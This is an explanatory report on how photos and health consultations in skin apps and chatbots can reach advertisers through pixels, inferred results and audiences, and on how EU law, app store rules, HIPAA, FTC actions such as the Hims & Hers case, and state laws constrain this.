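A developer can keep a mole photo on the user's phone and still reveal to an advertising company why the user took it. Advertisers rarely need the photo itself. For a company that sells acne cream, a record that someone has just started an acne consultation is more useful than a selfie it would first have to analyse.

### Four routes from a photo to an ad

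The most direct way to target advertising with a photo is to analyse it for that purpose. A developer could run a second model on an acne selfie to estimate the user's age from her wrinkles, then show her an ad for anti-ageing cream. Apps that recommend products based on a selfie come close to this if brands pay for the recommendations.

A developer can also use the condition inferred by the medical analysis to target ads. If the classifier returns "moderate acne", the developer can delete the selfie, keep that result and use it to choose ads for years.

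A tracking pixel or SDK is another company's code inside a website or app. It reports what users do there, such as starting an acne consultation, and the company that receives the report can target ads at the same person elsewhere. This can happen even if neither the photo nor the result leaves the app.

Finally, an app can show contextual ads, which are chosen based on what is on the screen rather than a profile of the user. For example, it might show an ad for psoriasis cream beside the words "possible psoriasis". Contextual ads are usually the least intrusive kind because they don't require anyone to store data about the user. But if a user taps the ad, the advertiser may be able to work out their result, since it paid to appear only beside that result.

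### One acne consultation, field by field

Suppose Example Skin, the invented developer from the consent screen, adds an acne consultation to its website and installs a pixel from AdCo, an invented social network that sells ads. When a user clicks "Start", the pixel sends AdCo an event, a short message of labelled fields.

| Field | Value | What AdCo can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | StartConsultation | She wants treatment and is not just reading |
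| Page address | /acne/start?severity=severe&area=face | What she thinks she has, how bad it is and where |
| Page title | "Your acne consultation" | The condition again, even if the address is vague |
| Time | 14 March, 21:42 | When she looked for help |
| Cookie ID | A number AdCo stored in her browser earlier | Which other websites with AdCo's pixel she has visited |
| Hashed email | 64 characters calculated from her email address | Which AdCo account is hers |
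| IP address and device | An address in Utrecht, an iPhone | Roughly where she is |
| Photo | Not sent | Nothing |

AdCo now knows that a particular member probably has severe acne on her face, although the event contains no photo, name or diagnosis.

The hashed email still works as an identifier. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, which hides the address from most strangers. But the same address always gives the same string, so a company that already has the address can recognize it. AdCo can hash its own members' addresses and look for a match.

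Real trackers collect several of these fields automatically. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the browser's traffic. Fifteen of the chatbots sent the address of the conversation page, or an identifier for the conversation, to outside companies. Meta's pixel collects the page address by default. The chatbot Kimi put words from the question into the page title, which reached Google's advertising business. Some chatbots also shared hashed email addresses.

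Jazlan and colleagues found that three chatbots sent readable parts of conversations to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visit. The researchers did not upload any photos, so their results don't show whether a replay would include one. But a chatbot's answer to a rash photo normally names possible conditions, and a replay of that text would reveal them even without the photo. Private chat modes substantially reduced the tracking.

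Example Skin can use the events AdCo receives in two ways. First, it can create a custom audience, a list of particular people, such as everyone who started the acne consultation in the past 30 days but did not pay. AdCo then shows them Example Skin's ads.

Example Skin can also ask AdCo for a lookalike audience, which is a group of other people who resemble those on the list. If 2,000 people started the consultation, AdCo can compare their ages, locations and interests with those of 10 million other members and pick the most similar 1%. That gives Example Skin another 100,000 people to advertise to, most of whom have never visited its website. If 30% of them have acne, 30,000 people may wonder how AdCo knew, and the other 70,000 will see ads for a condition they don't have.

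Meta's terms forbid businesses to send it health information, and the company has filters meant to catch it. A filter can easily detect "acne" in a page address but is much less likely to flag an event called "Form7". A custom audience built from that event would work just as well, because everyone on the list would still have started the same consultation. Several American cases against health apps concern events much like this invented one.

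### Testing the promise about images

"We do not use your images for ads" is a much narrower promise than many users would think. They would take it to mean that a skin app keeps their skin problems away from advertisers.

| What the developer does | Does it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| Analyses the selfie to choose an ad | Yes |
| Chooses ads from the result "moderate acne" | Arguably, though the developer could say it used the result and not the image |
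| Reports the start of an acne consultation to AdCo | No |
| Shows a psoriasis ad beside "possible psoriasis" | Arguably, for the same reason as with "moderate acne" |
| Shows every user the same sunscreen ad | No |

The developer could send AdCo an event for every consultation without breaking the literal wording of its promise. The broader wording of Google's promise for DermAssist covered data as well as images. SkinVision's promise never to use health data for marketing is also broader, but it is unclear whether the company counts a record of someone opening a skin cancer app as health data.

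A better promise would be: "We do not use your photos, answers, results or use of this app to choose ads, and we do not send them to advertising companies." Under this promise, Example Skin could still show everyone the sunscreen ad but could not install AdCo's pixel on the consultation page. Outside researchers could check for the pixel by recording the page's network traffic.

### How ChatGPT chooses ads

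The company that runs a general chatbot may both receive the photo and sell the ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It had added the United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries by August, when its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 European countries.

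By 21 October, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but its own figures, 63 countries in September plus 26 new ones, add up to 89.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses them partly from the topic and intent of the current conversation, the user's general location and the advertiser's targeting choices. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats, memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Switching personalisation off limits OpenAI to the current conversation but does not remove the ads. Paid plans above Go and Temporary Chats have no ads. Free users can also opt out of ads in exchange for lower limits and fewer features.

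Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, not conversations, names or email addresses. A company that advertises a rash cream therefore can't look up who saw the ad or what they had uploaded.

Information can also flow from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI offers advertisers custom audiences and pixel tracking, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*. Its American privacy policy, quoted in Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus*, allows it to receive information, including about purchases, from advertisers and other data partners. If a woman taps an ad for an acne treatment and buys the treatment on a website with OpenAI's pixel, OpenAI could learn about the purchase, which puts it in much the same position as AdCo.

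Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU* describes an update to the pixel that lets advertisers ask visitors for permission to track them and stops tracking visitors who withdraw it. Advertisers can also exclude particular actions from tracking. A skin clinic could exclude consultations, but it would have to choose to.

### When an ad may appear beside a rash

OpenAI has narrowed its promise to keep ads away from health topics since the launch. In February, it said ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, it stopped blocking ads from all medical advice by default, according to the change history in its *Ad policies*.

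The version of 20 November bars ads from conversations about "a sensitive health condition" that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, but does not define "sensitive". OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention does not necessarily keep ads out. The help page still gives a simpler rule, that ads cannot appear near personal health topics.

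If a man uploads a photo of a groin rash and asks whether it could be herpes, the policy should keep ads out of the conversation. It is less clear whether it would do so if a woman uploads a photo of dry elbows and asks for a good moisturiser, because the question is about shopping but the picture may show psoriasis. Someone who asks what to pack for Spain and adds that heat makes his eczema worse has probably mentioned his condition only in passing, so he might see an ad for sun cream.

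OpenAI separately decides which health companies may advertise. In the United States, it may approve some that sell medical tests, minor cosmetic procedures or consumer medical apps, as well as hospitals and disease-awareness campaigns. A mole-checking app, an acne-scar clinic or a psoriasis campaign could therefore qualify. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service launched in November to help eligible American hospital groups advertise in ChatGPT. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits ads for medical products and services.

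Even if a dermatology clinic is approved to advertise, the placement rule still prevents its ad from appearing beside a photo of someone's rash. The ad could appear when a user asks which clinics are open on Saturday. She would then struggle to tell whether ChatGPT had chosen it based on that question or on last week's conversation about her mole.

That uncertainty arises because the rule restricts where ads appear but not what information OpenAI uses to choose them. OpenAI says on its help page that it may use memories and recent chats to select an ad, but does not say whether it excludes those about health. If ChatGPT has stored a memory of a user's eczema, OpenAI could in theory keep ads out of the eczema conversation and still use the memory to choose a detergent ad the next day. There is no evidence that this has happened, and OpenAI may well filter out such memories. Users can turn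 off the use of past chats and memories for ads.

### How well does OpenAI recognise health conversations?

The placement rule works only if software recognises the conversations that the rule is meant to protect. In *Ad policies*, OpenAI says it uses language models and classifiers when reviewing ads and advertisers, and looks at the content and context of each conversation. It also accepts that no review system is perfect.

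The change in April made these conversations harder to recognise. To block all medical advice, the software only had to recognise a medical subject. Now it must also determine whether a real person close to the user has the condition, whether the condition is sensitive and whether it is central to the conversation.

Photos make this harder still. Someone may upload a picture of a rash and type only "What is this?", with no medical words. To recognise a health question, the software would need to examine the picture or wait for ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's policy does not mention uploaded pictures. If the software does examine them, OpenAI is analysing photos for its advertising system, although in this case to withhold an ad.

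Even a small error rate would affect many people. Suppose 100 million of the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week have one sensitive health conversation on a plan with ads. If the filter misses 1% of those conversations, ads could appear in a million sensitive conversations a week. OpenAI could lower that number with a stricter filter, but it would also block ads in more harmless conversations and lose the revenue.

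No published test measures how often the rule fails. The closest figure comes from SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. It ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and found ads on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Those ads don't necessarily break the rule, because a commercial healthcare prompt can be about buying something, such as an electric toothbrush, rather than about a personal illness. SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, so readers can't check how many were about illness. The figure does show that a health-related subject alone doesn't keep ads out.

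SE Ranking also found that 14.35% of ads were no closer in meaning to the prompt they appeared beside than to a randomly chosen one. An ad beside a health question therefore does not prove that OpenAI used the question to choose the ad.

In a larger audit, academic researchers created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, compared with about 26 per 100 prompts in SE Ranking's test, so the rate depends heavily on what people ask. The magazine reports no result for personal health conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also presents the audit, focusing on who sees the ads.

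The researchers found that the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every $1,000 rise in the income associated with an account, which compounds to about 45% over a $30,000 difference. They could not explain the pattern. If it also holds for health conversations, mistakes by the filter would affect poorer users more often.

To test the rule properly, a researcher could upload the same photo of a scaly elbow in two conversations, asking in one whether it is psoriasis and in the other which cream to buy, and repeat this with many photos and accounts. She would also need to ask ordinary shopping questions for comparison, because ChatGPT may show no ad when no advertiser wanted the space, and that could be mistaken for a successful filter.

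### Meta AI and Claude

Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads on its social networks since December 2025. The change applies to text and voice conversations, except those of users in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Meta says it will not use conversations about health for ads. It is unclear how the company will apply this exclusion, according to the study, whose participants worried about ads based on what they had told chatbots.

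On paper, Meta's exclusion closes the gap in OpenAI's rule because it limits what information the company uses for ads, not just where ads appear. If Meta classifies a conversation about a rash as health, that conversation should not influence an ad on Instagram later. But Meta, like OpenAI, has to decide which conversations count as health. It could treat acne as a health subject or as an interest in skincare, which is far more valuable to advertisers.

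Meta's exclusion is also harder for users to check. If ChatGPT shows an ad beside a conversation about a rash, the user can see that something may have gone wrong. But an acne ad on Instagram may result from a conversation with Meta AI, a pixel on a clinic's website or the user's age.

Anthropic avoids the classification problem by keeping ads out of its chatbot, Claude. It ran a campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", as quoted by Digitalis. In March 2026, neither Claude nor Google's Gemini showed sponsored buttons in its answers, according to Search Engine Land, although Google had not ruled them out.

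Anthropic's promise is the easiest of the three to verify, since any ad in Claude would break it. But it has limits. In the test by Jazlan and colleagues, Claude's website sent the page title, which contained a keyword from the question, to the customer support company Intercom. And a skin app that uses Claude to analyse photos can still show ads or install AdCo's SDK, because the promise covers only Anthropic's own chatbot.

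### What European law allows

In the European Union, Example Skin would need the user's consent before running AdCo's pixel. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. An acne consultation doesn't need an advertising cookie, so that exception wouldn't apply. The consent requirement applies even if the information is not personal data.

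The event is also health data under the broad reading in Lindenapotheke, so the GDPR requires explicit consent or another exception. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the CJEU held that Meta can be processing special category data when it collects information about visits to other companies' sensitive websites and apps. AdCo therefore couldn't avoid the rule by saying it received only a web address. Example Skin would share responsibility for collecting and sending the event, because the CJEU held in Fashion ID (2019) that a website owner who embeds such code is a joint controller for that step.

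Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their health or interests. If AdCo's social network showed acne ads to people because they had started the consultation, it would probably break this rule.

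The ban led LinkedIn to stop letting advertisers in the EU target people based on their LinkedIn group memberships, which can reveal sensitive information. LinkedIn made the change in 2024, after campaign groups complained and the European Commission asked questions.

The ban applies less clearly to lookalike audiences. AdCo uses health data about the 2,000 people who started the consultation to find the other 100,000, but it may know nothing about their health. AdCo could argue that it profiled them only by age and interests. A regulator could answer that AdCo was using those details to predict who has acne.

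The main limit of Article 26 is that it covers only online platforms, such as Instagram and TikTok, which store information from users and make it public at the users' request. A mole checker that shows each photo only to the person who uploaded it is not a platform, so Article 26 would not stop it from using the results to choose ads. Adding a public forum for progress photos could bring the app under the rule, unless the forum were only a minor feature. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt even if they run a platform.

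A private ChatGPT conversation probably does not fall under Article 26, since OpenAI does not publish it. Treating ChatGPT as a search engine would not settle whether Article 26 applies, because the article mentions only platforms. The GDPR would still apply, because choosing an ad based on someone's description of her own rash uses her health data, whether OpenAI calls the ad contextual or targeted.

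OpenAI's help page says that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI asks users for explicit consent to personalised ads and uses only the current session and approximate location for those who don't give it. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the launch. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* says that a company might rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent, but that would not be enough for health data. The Digital Services Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, and OpenAI's initial exclusion of personalised ads did not cover it. The UK has its own version of the GDPR and its own rules on consent to tracking.

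### Ads aimed at teenagers with acne

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act protects minors more broadly. A platform that is reasonably certain a user is under 18 may not show her ads based on profiling that uses her personal data, sensitive or not. AdCo could not use a 15-year-old's acne event, her age or her taste in music to choose ads for her. It could still show a contextual acne ad beside a skincare video.

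A platform does not have to collect extra data to find out whether a user is a minor. A teenager who gave a false date of birth may therefore see targeted ads unless other information makes the platform reasonably certain that she is a minor. This ban also applies only to services that count as platforms, so it would not cover an ordinary acne app with no public posts, even if most of its users were at school.

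OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age users give and on a prediction based on signals such as the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT. An adult with acne who asks for help with homework might be mistaken for a minor and stop seeing ads, which would do little harm. It would be worse to mistake a 16-year-old for an adult, because the teenager would lose the protection from ads.

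### Apple's and Google's rules for apps

App store rules can cover the small skin apps that the Digital Services Act leaves out. Apple prohibits developers from using or disclosing data gathered in a "health, fitness, and medical research context" for advertising or marketing. A photo or result from a mole checker seems to fit that description, as does a logged event showing that someone started an acne consultation. Apple also bans in-app ads that target people by sensitive data such as health data, and requires apps to let users see all the information used to target an ad.

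Apple allows some uses of health data that improve "health management", if the user gives permission. A developer might claim that an offer for acne cream qualifies, but accepting that argument would allow most of what the ban prohibits.

iPhone apps must also ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read her phone's advertising ID. Apple's rules also forbid the developer from using a hashed email address instead, but Apple can't see everything the developer's server sends to AdCo. The permission request does not appear if she uses Example Skin's website in a browser.

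Google Play's clearest ban is narrower than Apple's. Developers may not use data from Health Connect, Android's shared store for health and fitness records, for ads. A photo from the phone's camera does not come from Health Connect, so this ban does not cover it. Google also bans the sale of other sensitive data and requires developers to use it only for purposes that users would reasonably expect. Few people who photograph a rash would expect to see related ads elsewhere, so many advertising uses should fail that test, but developers have more room to argue that a use is allowed than they do under Apple's rule.

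Little is known about how strictly either company enforces these rules. The totals they publish for rejected apps do not show how many broke the rules on health data. Georgiou and colleagues found undisclosed trackers in wellness apps, which suggests that store reviewers do not reliably compare an app's code with its policy, although it does not prove that the apps broke the ban. Some of the health apps in the American cases also shared data with advertising companies for years while available in the stores.

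## Which American rules protect photos held outside a clinic?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, which treats a mole photo linked to a person as health data no matter who holds it. American protection depends largely on who holds the photo, so a patient can lose most federal health privacy protection by sending it to a different company.

### One photo, three holders

Suppose a woman in Ohio photographs a rash on her chin and sends the picture to her dermatologist's patient portal, a telehealth company and a skin app with no clinicians.

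The dermatologist almost certainly has to follow HIPAA, which applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that handle their claims, and providers that send certain transactions electronically, such as a bill to an insurer. The company that runs the portal is the dermatologist's contractor and may use the photo only as HIPAA and its contract allow.

The practice can use the photo to treat her, get paid and check the quality of its care without asking her. If outside researchers want the identifiable photo to train a classifier, the practice normally needs her written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. But the practice may de-identify the photo without asking her, and HIPAA then no longer applies to the photo. Google received its early clinical training photos in de-identified form.

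Whether HIPAA covers a telehealth company depends on how the company is organised. If its clinicians bill insurers, HIPAA covers them, and the company is probably their contractor when it passes them a patient's photo. If they take only card payments and never send an electronic claim, HIPAA may not cover anyone involved. A company can also be a contractor during a consultation but an ordinary retailer when the same patient browses its acne creams. The patient would have trouble telling which role the company is in.

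HIPAA usually doesn't cover a skin app, because the app's developer is neither a health provider nor working for one. If a patient downloads a photo from her dermatologist's portal and uploads it to the app or to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the dermatologist's copy but usually not the one she uploaded.

| | Dermatologist's portal | Telehealth company | Skin app without clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
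| Does HIPAA apply? | Yes | Depends on billing and on the company's role | Usually not |
| Using identifiable health data for someone else's marketing | Signed authorisation | Signed authorisation if HIPAA applies; otherwise consumer and state law | Consumer and state law |
| Main federal enforcer | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | HHS, the FTC or both | FTC |

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, even when a clinic has plainly broken it. They can complain to HHS or sue under another law.

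### What a clinic needs before it can use a photo for marketing

HIPAA defines marketing as a communication that encourages people to buy or use a product or service. A clinic generally needs a patient's written authorisation before it uses or discloses her health information for marketing. A dermatologist who wants to give a skincare brand a list of acne patients must therefore get signed authorisation from each patient on it.

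Without a patient's authorisation, a dermatologist can recommend a cream in person, or email patients about the practice's own laser treatment if no outside company pays for the message. If a drug maker pays the practice to email psoriasis patients about a new medicine, the practice needs the patients' authorisation and must tell them about the payment. Reminders about a medicine the patient already takes don't need authorisation, as long as any payment covers only the reasonable cost of sending them.

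The authorisation must describe the information, identify who may disclose and receive it, state the purpose and give an end date or event. It must also state that the patient can revoke it. The clinic generally can't refuse to treat a patient who won't sign. These requirements are much closer to the GDPR's explicit consent than to an "I accept" button, but they apply to far fewer companies.

Selling identifiable photos also requires authorisation, which must state that the clinic is being paid. Charging researchers the reasonable cost of preparing and sending photos does not count as a sale, but the clinic still needs authorisation or a waiver for the research.

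### The 2024 ruling on tracking pixels

Clinics can disclose health information to advertising companies through tracking code on their websites as well as through lists. In December 2022, HHS issued guidance on how HIPAA applies to such tracking, and it revised the guidance in March 2024.

The hardest case was a public page that required no login. HHS said that a visitor's IP address, combined with her visit to a page about a particular illness, could be protected health information if she was there about her own health, but not if she was a student reading the page for an essay. A hospital with a pixel on its eczema page could not tell why each visitor was there.

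In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), Mark Pittman, a federal judge in Texas, struck down this part of the guidance, holding that HHS had gone beyond the law. He reasoned that an IP address and a page visit do not reveal someone's health unless the reason for the visit is also known. HHS appealed but withdrew the appeal that August.

The ruling does not permit a pixel to report what patients do after they log in to a portal, and a page for uploading mole photos would normally require a login. The ruling also does not affect the FTC's powers over consumer apps.

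Judge Pittman treated uncertainty about the visitor's motive as a reason to deny protection, but in Lindenapotheke the CJEU protected medicine orders even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

### What the FTC can do without a health privacy law

The FTC oversees most skin apps under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a mole checker's home page promises "we never share your photos" and the developer sends them to a data broker, that is a simple case of deception. The FTC has long held that a correction in small print does not make up for a misleading headline.

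A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test matters for apps that make no promises about users' photos. A developer that secretly sold photos of users' groins might not have lied to them, but they could hardly have avoided the harm.

The FTC has less power to make companies pay. It generally can't get a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's practice of going straight to court for refunds under another part of the Act. The FTC therefore has good reason to look for a more specific rule that the company has also broken.

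The Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw information from more than one source and that exist mainly for the user. If someone acquires identifiable health information from such a record without the user's authorisation, the company must notify the user and the FTC within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people in one state, the company must also notify the media there. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

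Under this rule, a company can cause a breach through its own disclosures, not only by being hacked. The FTC took that position in 2021 and wrote it into the rule in 2024, so deliberately sending a user's acne result to AdCo, the invented advertising network, without her authorisation would count as a breach.

Whether the rule covers a skin app depends on the app's design. In one FTC example, the rule covers a blood sugar app that takes readings from the user and dates from her phone's calendar. The developer of a mole checker that combines photos with the phone's location to show the UV index would therefore have trouble arguing that the app is exempt. A tool that accepts one photo, returns an answer and keeps no record probably falls outside the rule.

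### The case against Hims & Hers

The FTC's largest current case of this kind is against Hims & Hers, a telehealth company with about 2.6 million subscribers that sells treatments for skin problems, hair loss, sexual problems, mental illness and obesity. The FTC, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection and California, represented by Los Angeles County, sued the company on 29 July 2026. Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the suit on 10 November (FTC, 2026).

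No court has ruled on any of the claims. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to, a standard far below proof.

In August, the plaintiffs refiled the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) without the redactions in the first public version. The complaint describes two ways in which Hims allegedly told advertising companies who wanted which treatment.

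The first was customer lists. Hims allegedly uploaded about 14 million email addresses to Meta between September 2020 and June 2023, and Meta matched about 10 million (71%) to its users. The number of people may be smaller, since the same address could appear on several lists. Hims used the lists for custom and lookalike audiences, like those in the invented AdCo example.

The names of the lists revealed health information that the email addresses alone did not. One was "All Time Hims ED Purchasers", where ED stands for erectile dysfunction. Other names used codewords, including "Zeus" for the same condition and "Apollo" for mental health. The FTC alleges that Hims told Meta what the words meant, and that Meta employees wrote the conditions beside them in internal messages. If so, the codewords would have done little to hide people's conditions from Meta.

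The second way was automatic tracking through Meta's pixel and a similar tool that can send data from a company's own server. Hims allegedly sent Meta about 8 million events showing that someone had created an account or submitted a medical intake form. The events contained the type of treatment and identifiers such as email and IP addresses.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, allegedly received five lists with more than a million email addresses in total. The plaintiffs also name 13 other companies whose pixels Hims placed on its website, including Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Pinterest and Reddit. They allege that "many" of these pixels shared health information, so it is unclear whether all 13 received it. *A View from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, stresses that the allegations are not specific to Meta and Snap.

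The plaintiffs do not allege that Hims sent photos to advertisers, and none of the list names they quote concern skin. But Hims offers skin treatment through the same websites, so an acne patient who submitted an intake form could have triggered the same kind of event.

### What Hims promised and how it answers

The legal claims depend on comparing this alleged sharing with what Hims told its customers. Until at least late August 2023, Hims assured them on its home page that their medical records and sensitive information were "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care". It also advertised a "100% online, private, and secure process", and its paid influencers described the service as "discreet". According to the FTC, the sharing continued until at least May 2024.

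The July complaint had nine counts. Two of the FTC's counts directly concerned privacy, one alleging false promises and the other a failure to disclose the sharing. A third concerned the intake forms, which allegedly led people to expect a consultation before they paid. Three more relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal law on online subscriptions. California and Utah brought the other three under their own consumer laws.

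The subscription law requires a company to disclose the important terms of a subscription clearly before it takes a customer's billing details. The FTC says the terms Hims failed to disclose include the dates of charges and the sharing of health data. If a court accepts this, the FTC could seek money over the data sharing under a law written mainly to stop unwanted charges.

*Hims & Hers faces seven states* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended complaint has 16 counts. The seven new counts rely on the consumer laws of the five states that joined, and one of Florida's two counts treats sharing health data as both unfair and deceptive. Every state except Utah also joined the subscription claims. Florida can seek up to $50,000 per violation and California up to $2,500 under each of two laws, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

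None of the counts relies on HIPAA, which the FTC does not enforce, or on the Health Breach Notification Rule. In *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis considers it notable that the regulators used general consumer law instead of a health privacy statute. The FTC does not explain in the complaint why it left out the breach rule. It may have wanted to avoid a dispute over whether Hims is exempt, because the rule does not apply to health providers covered by HIPAA or contractors acting for them.

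Hims called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said its privacy policy gives customers a say in what happens to their data, and that anything patients tell their clinicians "is used only in providing care".

On 22 October, Hims asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argue that the privacy policy "clearly discloses" the advertising practices, according to The Dispute Index's *Hims defends its privacy disclosures against FTC health-data allegations* (2026). They quote a passage that allows Hims to share sensitive information, including health data, with advertising partners, except for what the policy calls Protected Information. They also argue that the words "private" and "discreet" described online access to care.

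That second argument is reasonable for "discreet", which a customer might take to mean no waiting room or a plain parcel. It is much weaker for the promise that only medical providers would see sensitive information, because a customer who read that would have no reason to search the privacy policy for an exception covering Meta.

The argument about the policy also depends on which version applied when the alleged sharing took place, and the Dispute Index notes that the quoted passage does not establish this. The uploads to Meta allegedly began in 2020, so a clause added later would not cover the earliest ones.

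A similar private lawsuit gives Hims some support. In September 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over data from BlueChew, which sells erectile dysfunction medicine online. The judge found that BlueChew's revised policy clearly disclosed that it would share health information for advertising (Kim, 2025, *Google, Meta Beat BlueChew Users' Privacy Suit, For Now*). But those users were suing Google and Meta for gathering the data, whereas the FTC accuses Hims of misleading its own customers, and a policy that gives the recipients of data a defence does not necessarily excuse the company that made promises to its customers.

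Judge Vince Chhabria scheduled a hearing for 7 January 2027 on Hims's request to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026). The date may move because the five states joined after he set it, and a company normally has to respond again to an amended complaint. If the judge lets the case continue, he will have decided only that the allegations would break the law if true.

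### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral

Three earlier companies settled similar claims instead of fighting them, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, had promised not to share health information with advertisers. The FTC alleged that it sent details of users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others, and used lists of people who had bought particular medicines to target them with ads. This was the first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. GoodRx had not notified its users because it did not regard its own advertising as a breach.

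BetterHelp, an online counselling service, allegedly shared email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its mental health questionnaire with companies including Facebook and Snapchat. Even signing up revealed that someone was looking for therapy.

Cerebral, a mental health telehealth company, allegedly used tracking code that sent data about nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others. It had already reported the disclosures to HHS as a HIPAA breach, so the same tracking code brought it under both HHS and the FTC.

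| Company | Settlement | Money | Limit on advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx | 2023 | $1.5 million civil penalty | May not share users' health information with third parties for advertising |
| BetterHelp | 2023 | $7.8 million for refunds, with no civil penalty | May not share health information for advertising, or other personal data to target past visitors and users again |
| Cerebral | 2024 | $5.1 million for refunds and a $10 million civil penalty, cut to $2 million because it could not pay | May not use or disclose personal and health information for most advertising |

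GoodRx paid the least, although the FTC had a specific rule to use against it. For a company of its size, the $1.5 million was probably less of a deterrent than losing a way to find customers. The advertising bans are also stronger than a duty to ask for consent, because the companies can't avoid them by redesigning a consent button. But the bans bind only those three companies, and a skin app that has never settled with the FTC can still ask its users to allow the same practices.

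A settlement with the FTC does not end private lawsuits. In July 2025, more than two years after GoodRx settled, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a motion to dismiss in a proposed class action against GoodRx, Criteo, Meta and Google (*Order re Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

### The verdict against Meta over Flo

In these cases, the FTC acted against the company that sent the data. Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, also sued a company that received their data, and won.

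Flo had installed SDKs from Meta, Google and others. When a user entered information about her periods or a pregnancy, the app could report it to those companies as an event with a revealing name. The FTC settled with Flo in 2021 without a fine but required it to get users' consent before sharing their health information. Users sued separately, and Flo and Google settled before the jury reached a verdict.

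In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found Meta liable under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law, for intentionally eavesdropping on or recording users' confidential communications without their consent. Meta had argued that it did not want such data and that its terms barred developers from sending it.

This verdict is a finding, unlike the allegations against Hims, but it decided liability, not the amount of damages. California's law allows $5,000 per violation, so a million violations would in theory come to $5 billion. The verdict does not bind other courts, and judges have disagreed about how a law about telephone calls applies to apps. Still, it gives advertising companies a reason to examine what skin apps send them. AdCo could no longer assume that a line in its terms would protect it if developers kept reporting acne consultations to it.

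### Washington, Maryland and Illinois

Several states have passed privacy laws that cover some of the companies HIPAA leaves out. The laws of Washington, Maryland and Illinois differ so much that Example Skin, the invented developer, could legally do something in one state that would be illegal in another.

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024 and to small businesses since that June. It protects information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health, including health information a company infers. A mole photo, a classifier's score for it and a record that someone sought acne treatment would all normally qualify.

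In Washington, Example Skin needs no separate consent to check a mole, because the user has asked for that service. It would need her consent to train on the photo, specifically for that purpose, because training goes beyond what the check requires. Sharing the photo for any purpose other than the check requires another, separate consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as either consent, much as under the GDPR.

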